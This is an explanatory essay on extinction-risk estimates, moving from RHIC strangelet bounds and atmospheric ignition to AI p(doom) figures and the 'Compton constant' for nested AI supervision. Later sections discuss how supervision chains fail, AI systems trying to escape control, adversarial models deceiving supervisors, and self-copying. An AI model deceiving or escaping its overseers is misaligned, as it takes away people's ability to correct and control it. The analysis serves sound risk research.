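Reviewers calculated the probabilities for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider as upper bounds, so they should not be read as estimates.

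Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to bound the risk from RHIC. They assumed that every collision of the right kind, on the Moon or in the collider, has the same small chance of making a dangerous strangelet. Under the most pessimistic of their three sets of assumptions, the Moon has in effect undergone about 100,000 times as many such collisions as RHIC would produce in its planned ten years. If RHIC had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, we would expect about one to have formed on the Moon by now and destroyed it. This gives a bound of 10⁻⁵. The other two sets of assumptions give 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

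The Moon would look the same if the chance of disaster were zero. The figures 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ differ by a factor of 500,000 because of different assumptions about how many lunar collisions count as fair tests, not because of disagreement about how dangerous the collider was. That number depends on how strangelets form and how fast they move.

The bounds are also weaker than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent points out that when we expect one event, there is a 37% chance of seeing none (e⁻¹, for events that happen independently). So if the risk from RHIC had been 1 in 100,000, the Moon's survival would not have been very surprising. We can rule out a risk with 95% confidence only if it would have led us to expect about three strangelets, which raises the bound to 3 in 100,000.

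The first version of the review by Busza and colleagues had bounds ten times weaker than the final one, and it used the phrase "comfortable margin of error" to describe two of them, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. Kent guesses that they reasoned as follows. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have met at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. The Moon's survival therefore rules out only a disaster that is nearly certain. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the Moon's chance of surviving would be 37%.

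Busza and colleagues dropped the phrase after Kent criticized it. In the acknowledgments of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they thank Kent "for correspondence on risk analysis". They also accepted that some further pessimistic assumptions would invalidate the bounds. Kent (2000) had examined such assumptions in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, while stressing that they did not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

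The bound from supernovas had a similar problem. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz made "a succession of worst-case choices" and put the probability that ten years of running RHIC would destroy the Earth at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸. (If strangelets consumed the Earth slowly, over as much as a billion years, their bound was a hundred times weaker.) They added that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent rejects this because 500 million years is 50 million decades. If the risk per decade were as high as the bound allows, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be 1, and the collider would probably destroy the Earth.

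None of this made RHIC dangerous. The reviewers' confidence came mainly from the theory of strangelets, to which they assigned no probability. The published numbers measured how much someone who distrusted that theory could learn from astronomical evidence.

### A probability that depends on an argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that even if Busza and colleagues, or Bethe, had produced a genuine and extremely small estimate, we shouldn't take it at face value. A safety report gives the chance of a disaster assuming that its argument is sound. We want to know the overall chance of a disaster, allowing for the possibility that the argument is flawed.

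Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and that the report looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that even if it is flawed, the disaster remains unlikely, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Then

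P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would still be about one in a million even if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

The same holds if the disaster is impossible according to the report, because the first term is then zero but the second is unchanged. The disagreement over ignition can be stated precisely in these terms, since Bethe could have been right that P(X|A) was zero while Compton was talking about P(X). With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 3 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there was one, the total would be three in a million. Compton surely didn't calculate his figure this way, but an estimate of that size is reasonable for someone who trusts an argument without having read it.

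Error rates in other fields suggest that arguments may be flawed as often as once in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in medicine and biology, which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that a life may depend on the arithmetic. Physicists are probably more careful in their calculations than busy nurses and doctors, but perhaps not thousands of times more careful.

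The literature on these risks is not encouraging, because it contains errors even in copying numbers, which is easier than doing the physics. Besides the two wrong versions of Compton's number, Stewart's essay mistranslates 10⁻⁵ as "one in ten thousand", and the published version of Kent's paper doubled Busza and colleagues' weakest bound, a mistake Kent corrected twelve years later.

### Castle Bravo and other ways to be wrong

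Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

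Ord and colleagues' main example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb test that yielded far more than predicted. The designers knew the relevant nuclear physics, but their model of the explosion neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Ord and colleagues find the example notable because this was a very serious experiment in a hard science, and people knew the stakes were high.

(They describe the neglected process as the decay of lithium-7. Lithium-7 is stable; fast neutrons from the explosion split it and produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The slip doesn't affect their point, and in a way supports it.)

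Nielsen remarks that it is fortunate physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. Castle Bravo shows that weapons physicists at Los Alamos could overlook a reaction, but we can't infer from it how likely a mistake about nitrogen was.

The more steps an argument has, the more chances there are for an error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' paper. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which they say would "easily overshadow" the published bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 0.3% is the chance of an error, not of a disaster. To get the risk of disaster from an error, we have to multiply the 0.3% by the chance of disaster if there is an error. The product exceeds the bound unless that second chance is below about 1 in 150,000. Their conclusion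 probably survives, but only because this threshold is so low.

### How bad a flaw would be

Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. For the LHC, they consider it "overly bold" to assume a value below 0.15% without a substantive argument, and they conclude that the safety report of the time shouldn't settle the question.

Ord and colleagues may be too pessimistic here. Finding a flaw in a safety argument takes us back to what we believed before we read it, rather than giving us a reason to expect the disaster, and most exotic disasters were unlikely to begin with. They rely on much the same thought when they answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid us to drop a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A stable black hole swallowing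 the Earth is more plausible than a pencil destroying it, but the formula provides no way to calculate how much more.

The corrections that physicists have made to these arguments are mildly reassuring. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The reviewers had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed its destruction. But when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, using evidence about when planets formed, they got an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe of 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the one Dar and colleagues had published.

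Wellerstein reports that in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the ignition calculation from first principles. Breit's group found better ways to think about the problem and reached essentially the same conclusion as the earlier work.

After Dudley revived the fear in 1975, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory simulated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the ocean. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter by the laboratory's director, describes the results. For the air, the physicists assumed a 375-megaton explosion and gave nitrogen nuclei a target area five times their geometric size. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. For the ocean, they assumed 500 megatons and over a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, and the water added 0.006%. They also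 simulated a chain proposed by the physicist J. R. McNally, in which the particles from one reaction strike further nuclei before slowing down. LA-602 had left open this kind of more complicated burning, but it also died out in the simulation.

A few harmless corrections are some evidence that the conclusions don't depend on any single step, but they are too few to show that only one flaw in a thousand would be disastrous.

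Several independent arguments are better than one because all of them have to fail before the conclusion loses its support. Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 study of black holes at the LHC because each of its three arguments matters only if the previous one fails. In *It is hard not to write satire*, Sandberg (2008) considers a less plausible fear, that the liquid helium used to cool the LHC might explode, and counts about seven independent reasons why it won't. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are wrong is 10⁻²¹.

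Arguments are seldom as independent as that multiplication requires. Kent points out that the bounds from the Moon and supernovas themselves depend on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory of strangelets might undermine both lines of argument. The studies by Konopinski, Breit and Livermore also share most of their physics. Together they protect well against arithmetic errors or an overlooked reaction, but less well against a wrong theory. Observations of stars help test the theory. Batzel notes that nobody has seen unexpectedly fast nitrogen burning in stars, despite their high temperatures and billions of years of existence.

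Ord and colleagues' argument may also be flawed, so they apply the formula to it as well. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million still raises the average to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### What happens to the gap with AI

Allowing for possible mistakes changes tiny probabilities a lot and large ones very little. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 10% risk that becomes 10.001%. The correction therefore raises the estimate for the bomb or the collider, leaves the estimate for AI about the same, and narrows the gap between them. A 10% risk is 100 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion risk, but only 100,000 times as large if the smaller risk is really one in a million.

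Ratios in the billions, obtained by dividing an estimate of AI risk by the strictest RHIC bound, are meaningless for two reasons. The bounds are upper limits rather than estimates, and nobody should be confident to one part in 50 billion that a long argument contains no mistake.

The gap remains large even if we allow for a flaw in the calculation. Suppose the wartime work on ignition had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would have meant a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. The risk at Trinity would then have been 1 in 10,000, and 10% is a thousand times that. To put the risk at Trinity near 10%, we would have to believe there was about a one in three chance that the calculation was wrong and a one in three chance that the air would burn if it was. Very little in the record suggests that anyone at Los Alamos believed this in 1945.

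Compton's limit of three in a million was the most risk he would accept, so a flaw in the calculations could affect only whether Trinity met it. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 1,000, the test stayed below the limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was less than 0.3%. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 100, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be less than 0.03%. The physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion and might have struggled to defend either number. People who hold AI companies to Compton's limit may be asking for more than the Manhattan Project could have demonstrated, although a company that expects a 10% risk fails by any of these standards.

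The formula also works differently for AI. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is meant to include everything, even the chance that Hubinger has misunderstood the problem, rather than being the output of a safety argument that might be unsound. Almost any mistake in a report's estimate of one in a billion will make the estimate too low, because there is so little room for the true figure to be lower. An estimate of 10% leaves plenty of room for the true figure to be higher or lower.

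## What the AI percentages mean and whether a calculation could replace them

People in the AI industry call an estimate like Hubinger's a p(doom), meaning a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They have shared these estimates for years, but most people outside the industry probably first heard of them in September 2026.

### How the numbers reached the public

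On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not dismiss it as fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful systems.

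Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He added that the company was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. He called the risk from existing models low, according to GDN Online, and did not explain how a future model might kill everyone.

Other senior figures gave warnings the same week. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Semafor reports. Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down. Veiga (2026) reports in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that Amodei warned that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve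 months. But the figure people argued about was Hubinger's 10%.

According to Axios, many saw his post as either a blunder or an attempt to use fear as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Marketing seems less likely, since few companies try to attract investors by saying they have no plan for controlling their product.

Some retellings shortened Hubinger's deadline. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% by 2030. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) also refers to a 10% risk "by decade's end". Coxon had used that earlier deadline, writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says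 AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. A 10% risk over four years instead of ten makes the yearly risk about two and a half times as large.

### What each person said

Journalists often list the best-known estimates side by side, though they describe different outcomes and several have no deadline.

Amodei gave his estimate at a conference in Washington in September 2025. Asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Those figures leave no chance of anything in between, so he was probably conveying a rough attitude. He did not say whether "badly" meant extinction. Other sources give ranges for his estimate without quoting him. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts it at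 10% to 25%, and Engels and colleagues put it at 10% to 20%.

Elon Musk said in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) notes in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that he was then raising billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI. The following year, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely AI was to annihilate humanity. Musk answered "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", in five to ten years, Reilly reports in The Spectator. He gave the same numbers for a vague outcome with no deadline as for annihilation within a decade, which suggests that the exact question made little difference to his answer.

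When CBS asked Geoffrey Hinton in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed and said somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*. Two years later he told CBS that there was "sort of" a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking over, and called this a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Axios reports the same range as his estimate of the chance of extinction, though a takeover might leave people alive.

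Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and the founder of AMI Labs, also thinks any number is a wild guess. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". But nobody has calculated the chance of nuclear war either, and doom could be much less likely than nuclear war while its probability is still far higher than Compton's three in a million.

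Online tables of p(doom) values list Yoshua Bengio at 50%, but that figure is hard to trace to a clear statement of his. His view that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable is easier to document, but it describes how much risk he would accept, not how likely he thinks extinction is.

Sam Altman has avoided giving a number. He said in July 2026 that AI probably wouldn't kill us all, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Reuters reports that when an interviewer asked him in September whether there was a 10% chance of extinction, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He did say a 10% risk would be unacceptable.

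| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| Musk | 2025 | 10–20% | AI annihilates humanity | 5 to 10 years |
| Hinton | 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | None |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |

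Most of these speakers also didn't say what conditions their percentages assumed. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance that companies will build superintelligence within ten years, and a 25% chance that it kills everyone if they do. That person could truthfully answer 10% or 25%, depending on how they understood the question. Compton's limit is comparable to the 25%, because he was considering what would happen if the bomb went off. Hubinger's figure seems to be an overall one, so if he has any doubt that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, he must think the risk from building it is higher than 10%.

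The conditions are hard to state. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant considers asking for the probability of doom if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, but objects that developers will have different techniques by the time they build it, so the answer could drastically overestimate the risk.

### A survey of 272 experts

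Asking a large group the same question would at least remove some of these inconsistencies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for the next five years, in three rounds in late 2025.

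The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. The experts still put five risks above 10%, and all 24 above 5%, even if people took practical steps to reduce them.

These figures resemble the p(doom) estimates, but Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe far more broadly. They counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the first threshold requires, and a single bad hurricane can cause more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may also have had different catastrophes in mind, and that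 some may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* began by reporting a 20% chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of harm that "could kill millions", although a purely financial disaster would also have counted. Adding up the 24 percentages would not give the total risk, because the risks overlap. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count both as a misuse of AI and as a result of its dangerous capabilities.

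Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarize what the experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. We can check this after a few months, but we can't check a 10% forecast of extinction the same way because we can't observe repeated cases.

Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. If we spread both risks evenly over time, Hubinger's estimate implies an annual risk more than twenty times as high.

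### Why 10% is not an upper bound

Setting an upper bound on a risk requires an observation that would probably be different if the risk were higher. The RHIC reviewers used the Moon's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment. The nearest equivalent for AI is that humanity has survived for about four years since the release of ChatGPT. If AI had the same chance of killing everyone each year, four years of survival would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 53%. Even this weak bound doesn't help with the argument about superintelligence, which concerns systems that don't exist yet.

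A belief that the risk is 10% doesn't rule anything out. Next month's evidence might persuade the same person that the risk is 40% or 1% without contradicting anything they had observed. Hubinger wrote ">10%", which gives a minimum for his estimate but no maximum.

Someone might also give a number because they know very little. In an interview with The Spectator Australia, Hinton gave what he called a "very sloppy" summary of Pascal, saying that if there are two alternatives and you understand very little about the situation, you should say 50%. Laplace has a better claim to this rule. By the same reasoning, a person who knew no nuclear physics in 1942 should have put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 50%. The answer also depends on how the alternatives are counted. If they are extinction, a takeover that people survive, peaceful coexistence, and AI that never becomes very powerful,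 the rule gives each a 25% chance.

Axios says that within an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the public has misunderstood the figure. Shendruk writes that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific", as though he knew something the rest of us didn't. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, contrasts Hubinger with the epidemiologists who advised on COVID. The epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one.

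Gold also points out that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019. This objection is weaker, because Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades and has no method for calculating the risk either. He gives much the same number and admits that it is a guess.

Gold would like researchers to warn people about the dangers without a "made-up probability". Christiano did this when he spoke of a meaningful risk. His wording avoids false precision, but a reader can't tell whether he means 1% or 30%, which makes it hard to disagree with him. A number is more useful if its author labels it as a guess and states the outcome, the deadline and the conditions. Hubinger did most of this. He labeled his number a personal view and stated the outcome and the deadline, but people who repeated it often left that label out.

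### What someone who believes in a 10% risk may do

A guess can still affect what the person who makes it should do. Imagine a cook who thinks there is a 10% chance that a basket of wild mushrooms is deadly. The cook has no data, and an expert might see at a glance that the mushrooms are harmless. It would still be wrong to serve them to guests who didn't know the risk, and the lack of data is a reason to find an expert first.

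The guests don't have to adopt the cook's 10%. If they know that this cook worries about everything, they may reasonably eat the mushrooms. Likewise, a stated p(doom) is weak evidence about AI and gives people who think Hubinger is mistaken little reason to change their minds, though it is much better evidence of what he thinks he is taking part in.

It doesn't follow that he should resign. He could say that he works in the kitchen to sort out the poisonous mushrooms, and that the meal would go ahead without him. This defense is more natural for someone who works on safety than for a chief executive who decides what to build. Musk gave a different answer in July 2025, when he said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". That may be how he honestly feels,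 but it gives everyone else no reason to accept the risk.

Altman's position is less clear because he has stated a limit but no estimate. He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop. But if nobody can estimate the risk, he has no obvious way to know whether it has passed 10%. Compton at least had physicists whose work could have given him a reason to stop. Anyone who finds a 10% risk unacceptable and still carries on is making a judgment about probability, even without mentioning a number, because they must think either that the risk is lower or that stopping would not reduce it.

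### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to replace these guesses with a calculation of the Compton constant, the chance of losing control of superintelligence. Engels and colleagues proposed the constant in an April 2025 paper, noting that regulators set numerical limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors, while guarantees for controlling advanced AI have mostly been qualitative.

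They have in mind a method of control in which people use an AI they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one. If that works, people then trust the stronger one and use it to supervise another that is stronger still. Every step has to work, so if each of four steps has a 90% chance of working, the whole chain has about a 66% chance. The Compton constant is the chance that at least one step in such a chain fails.

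Tegmark told The Guardian in May 2025 that it was not enough for companies to say that they felt good about their systems. "They have to calculate the percentage," he said. He hoped that if several companies did so and agreed on the result, this would create the "political will" for international safety rules.

The companies would presumably have to control more than one system, so Engels and colleagues, like Häggström, also worked out what happens when the danger recurs. Suppose that control can fail at each of a series of steps, that the chance of failure at each step is p, and that any failure is permanent. Then

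chance of still having control after n steps = (1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to one half after a number of steps that works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

half-life = log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

At p = 10%, the half-life is about 6.6 steps. At three in a million, it is about 231,000 steps. The half-life in years depends on how often steps occur. At a 10% risk per step, it is about 6.6 years with one step a year and about 13 months with one every two months. Engels and colleagues suggest that wise policy might make the steps less frequent, which would help even if nobody could reduce p.

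Hubinger's 10% estimate covers a whole decade, but it is easily mistaken for the risk per step in this formula. With one step a year, the estimate corresponds to a risk of about 1% per step and a half-life of 66 years. A 10% risk at every step would mean a 65% chance of losing control within the decade.

The formula also assumes that the risk at each step is independent, which may not hold for a subjective probability. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a method of control always works, and thinks that otherwise it fails the first time. They see a 10% chance of disaster at the first step and none after a success, because the success would show that the method works. Before the first step, their probability of keeping control throughout is 90% however many steps are planned, so it never falls to one half.

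Atmospheric ignition was closer to this second case. If Compton's figure of three in a million measured his doubt about a fact of nature, the first explosion would have removed most of that doubt, and exploding another 231,000 identical bombs would have added very little risk. AI probably falls somewhere between the two cases, because keeping control of one system is some evidence, but not proof, that people will keep control of the next, more capable one.

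### Whether the 90% is a calculation

Engels and colleagues tested AI models as supervisors of other models in four simplified settings. From the results, they estimated that chains of supervision spanning a fixed gap in ability would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time. Tegmark reported a 90% probability of an existential threat to The Guardian, but that figure does not appear in the paper's main text.

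The 90% may come from the lower end of that range, since a 9.4% chance of success is a 90.6% chance of failure. The estimated chance of failure was between 86% and 91% in three of the four settings and about 48% in the fourth. These figures also depend on the size of the gap, and the chance of failure generally rises as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues chose a gap at which people comparing two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times out of eleven. Nobody knows how large the gap between a superintelligence and its supervisor would be.

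Engels and colleagues did not present their results as the value of the Compton constant. They wrote that experts disagree about it, and that their method could estimate it once researchers had tried it in more realistic settings. They called their work "a first small step". (They also say that Hinton's estimate is high enough to make losing control the default outcome, which is hard to square with the 10% to 20% he gave CBS.)

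Compton probably didn't calculate anything, so LA-602 is a better standard for the 90%. In it, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller relied on well-tested laws and chose assumptions that overstated the danger wherever they lacked data, so better data could only strengthen their conclusion.

Engels and colleagues had no comparable laws. They fitted straight lines to the performance of existing models and assumed the lines would continue, so their estimates of the chance of failure could be too high or too low. They also had to instruct models to act as adversaries, and a future AI with real aims might be much better at deception than one playing a part. On the other hand, failure would be less likely if developers combined several methods of control, or if the AI did not try to escape at all.

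The last possibility makes a large difference. The experiments measure how often supervision fails when an AI is working against it. For the chance of losing control, we also need the chance that the AI would do so:

chance of losing control = chance that the AI tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

If an AI that tries to escape human control has a 90% chance of succeeding, and there is a 10% chance that it tries, the chance of losing control is 9%, close to the estimates that Tegmark wants to replace. The experiments cannot provide the first number, so someone would still have to guess it. Extinction would also require a further step after the loss of control.

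The 90% is therefore a calculation in the sense that people could reproduce the figures behind it and argue about the assumptions, which they can't do with Hubinger's estimate. But the 90% is not a calculation of the risk to humanity, and it lacks the margin for error that made LA-602 convincing.

LA-602 would not have satisfied Tegmark either, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller never calculated a percentage. They showed instead that the air would not gain energy faster than it lost it, which a disaster would have required. An AI developer could try to make a similar argument by showing that a model lacks some ability it would need to escape control, such as copying itself to another computer. OpenAI tried this kind of argument with GPT-4, but it gets weaker as developers make models more capable, whereas air's ability to hold heat does not improve.

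### Numbers from the developers

No leading developer seems to have published a numerical estimate of the chance of losing control since Tegmark asked for one. Hubinger was giving a personal opinion, Amodei was answering a question on stage, and Altman doubted that anyone could make such an estimate. A company also has little to gain from publishing one, because it would be admitting that it should stop if the figure were high, and people would ask how it had reached the figure if it were low.

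Tegmark expected calculated percentages to create political will. Hubinger offered only a guess, but within days millions of people were arguing about it, and Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI.

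## How small a risk of extinction must be, and what benefits can offset it

Even if everyone trusted an AI company's published estimate of the probability of disaster, someone would still have to decide whether it was small enough. In 2003 Kent complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how small such a risk must be, although physicists had already gone ahead with a bomb test and a collider. Kent's limit is extremely strict. Several writers have since argued that the benefits of AI could justify a risk of a few percent, or much more.

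### Kent's limits

Dar and colleagues put the risk that RHIC would destroy the Earth at no more than 2 in 100 million over ten years. That is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which few people worry about. But because a strangelet would kill everyone, the bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound from Busza and colleagues allows 60,000. Kent thinks it clear that RHIC would never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, say through a radiation hazard, whatever physicists hoped to learn from it.

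Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. If he meant that nobody should expect 120 people to die, he was right, because the true risk could be zero. Kent asks only whether a bound is reassuring by itself. He tests this by supposing that the true risk is as high as the bound allows and asking whether we would still go ahead. He adds that sensible people are averse to risk, which is why they buy insurance that costs them money on average. He therefore counts a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people.

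He then derives a limit from British rules on radiation:

1. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million per year.
2. The accidents covered by this rule would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent assumes five.
3. Killing the 6 billion people then alive would cause about a billion times as many deaths, so it would be at least a billion times as bad.
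4. The acceptable probability should therefore be at least a billion times smaller, which makes it 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a quadrillion) per year.

This counts only people now alive. To include future generations, Kent supposes that 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for its remaining billion years:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

That is 10 million times the number of people alive at once, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. Kent admits this step is controversial, because it is unclear who suffers a loss if future people never exist. He suggests asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Someone who says no has little reason to accept the stricter limit.

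Compton's three in a million, for a single bomb, is 3 billion times the looser of Kent's two annual limits.

### Starting from a different standard

Kent's limits depend on the choice of industry. Engels and colleagues cite two other limits, both from the United States: a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for aircraft, and a chance of core damage below 10⁻⁴ per year for nuclear reactors.

Suppose that the aircraft figure means the chance of a fatal crash, and that a plane carrying 200 people flies nonstop all year. Its yearly risk would be about 8%. The world has 40 million times as many people as the plane, so Kent's method would now allow a risk of extinction of about 2 in a billion per year, two million times his own limit. (Designers of airliners usually work to a stricter figure, about one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would bring the plane down. That would make the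 limit on extinction 10,000 times tighter.)

The reactor figure is harder to convert into deaths, because a damaged core may kill nobody. But it does affect Stuart Russell's argument from nuclear power, which starts from a 1 in 10 million chance of a meltdown per year. That is a thousand times stricter than the US limit of 1 in 10,000. If he had started from the US limit and still set the extinction limit 10 to 100 times lower, he would have allowed a risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. Evan Hubinger's 10% over a decade, or about 1% per year, would still be at least a thousand times too high by that limit.

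Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the colliders' risk with natural risks. An asteroid 10 kilometers across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe us out. According to the "asteroid test", an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ per year, a cautious estimate of the extinction risk from asteroids. Kent doubts that an unavoidable danger can justify adding an avoidable one. He points out that everyone now alive will probably die within 120 years anyway, and that this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. The danger from asteroids may also be avoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect them.

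### Whether such limits would ban physics

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), the objection to very strict limits is that they would stop science. Yudkowsky was responding to an unnamed speaker at a conference on global catastrophes, not to Kent. The speaker's policy, he argued, would forbid any experiment that created a new physical situation, because even a careful calculation of its safety might be mistaken. "You can weigh a rock, but you can't purify radium," he wrote. The LHC would be off the menu too, since its collisions resemble those of cosmic rays without being exactly the same. (The speaker denied that the policy went this far.)

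Yudkowsky's example is Marie Curie, who died from the effects of the radiation she studied. She could have avoided this only by being too frightened to study anything new. Radiation therapy has since saved far more people than radiation killed in her laboratory. A ban on physics at the right moment would also have prevented the Industrial Revolution.

The objection is serious for Kent. If a flaw in a safety argument would leave a one in a million chance of disaster, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in a billion to meet his limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Hardly any argument as long as a safety report is that reliable. Some published bounds look small enough. AI Impacts notes that Busza and colleagues used the record of cosmic-ray collisions to put the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But that bound also holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and AI Impacts is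 skeptical because nobody could have survived to observe vacuum decay if cosmic rays had caused it.

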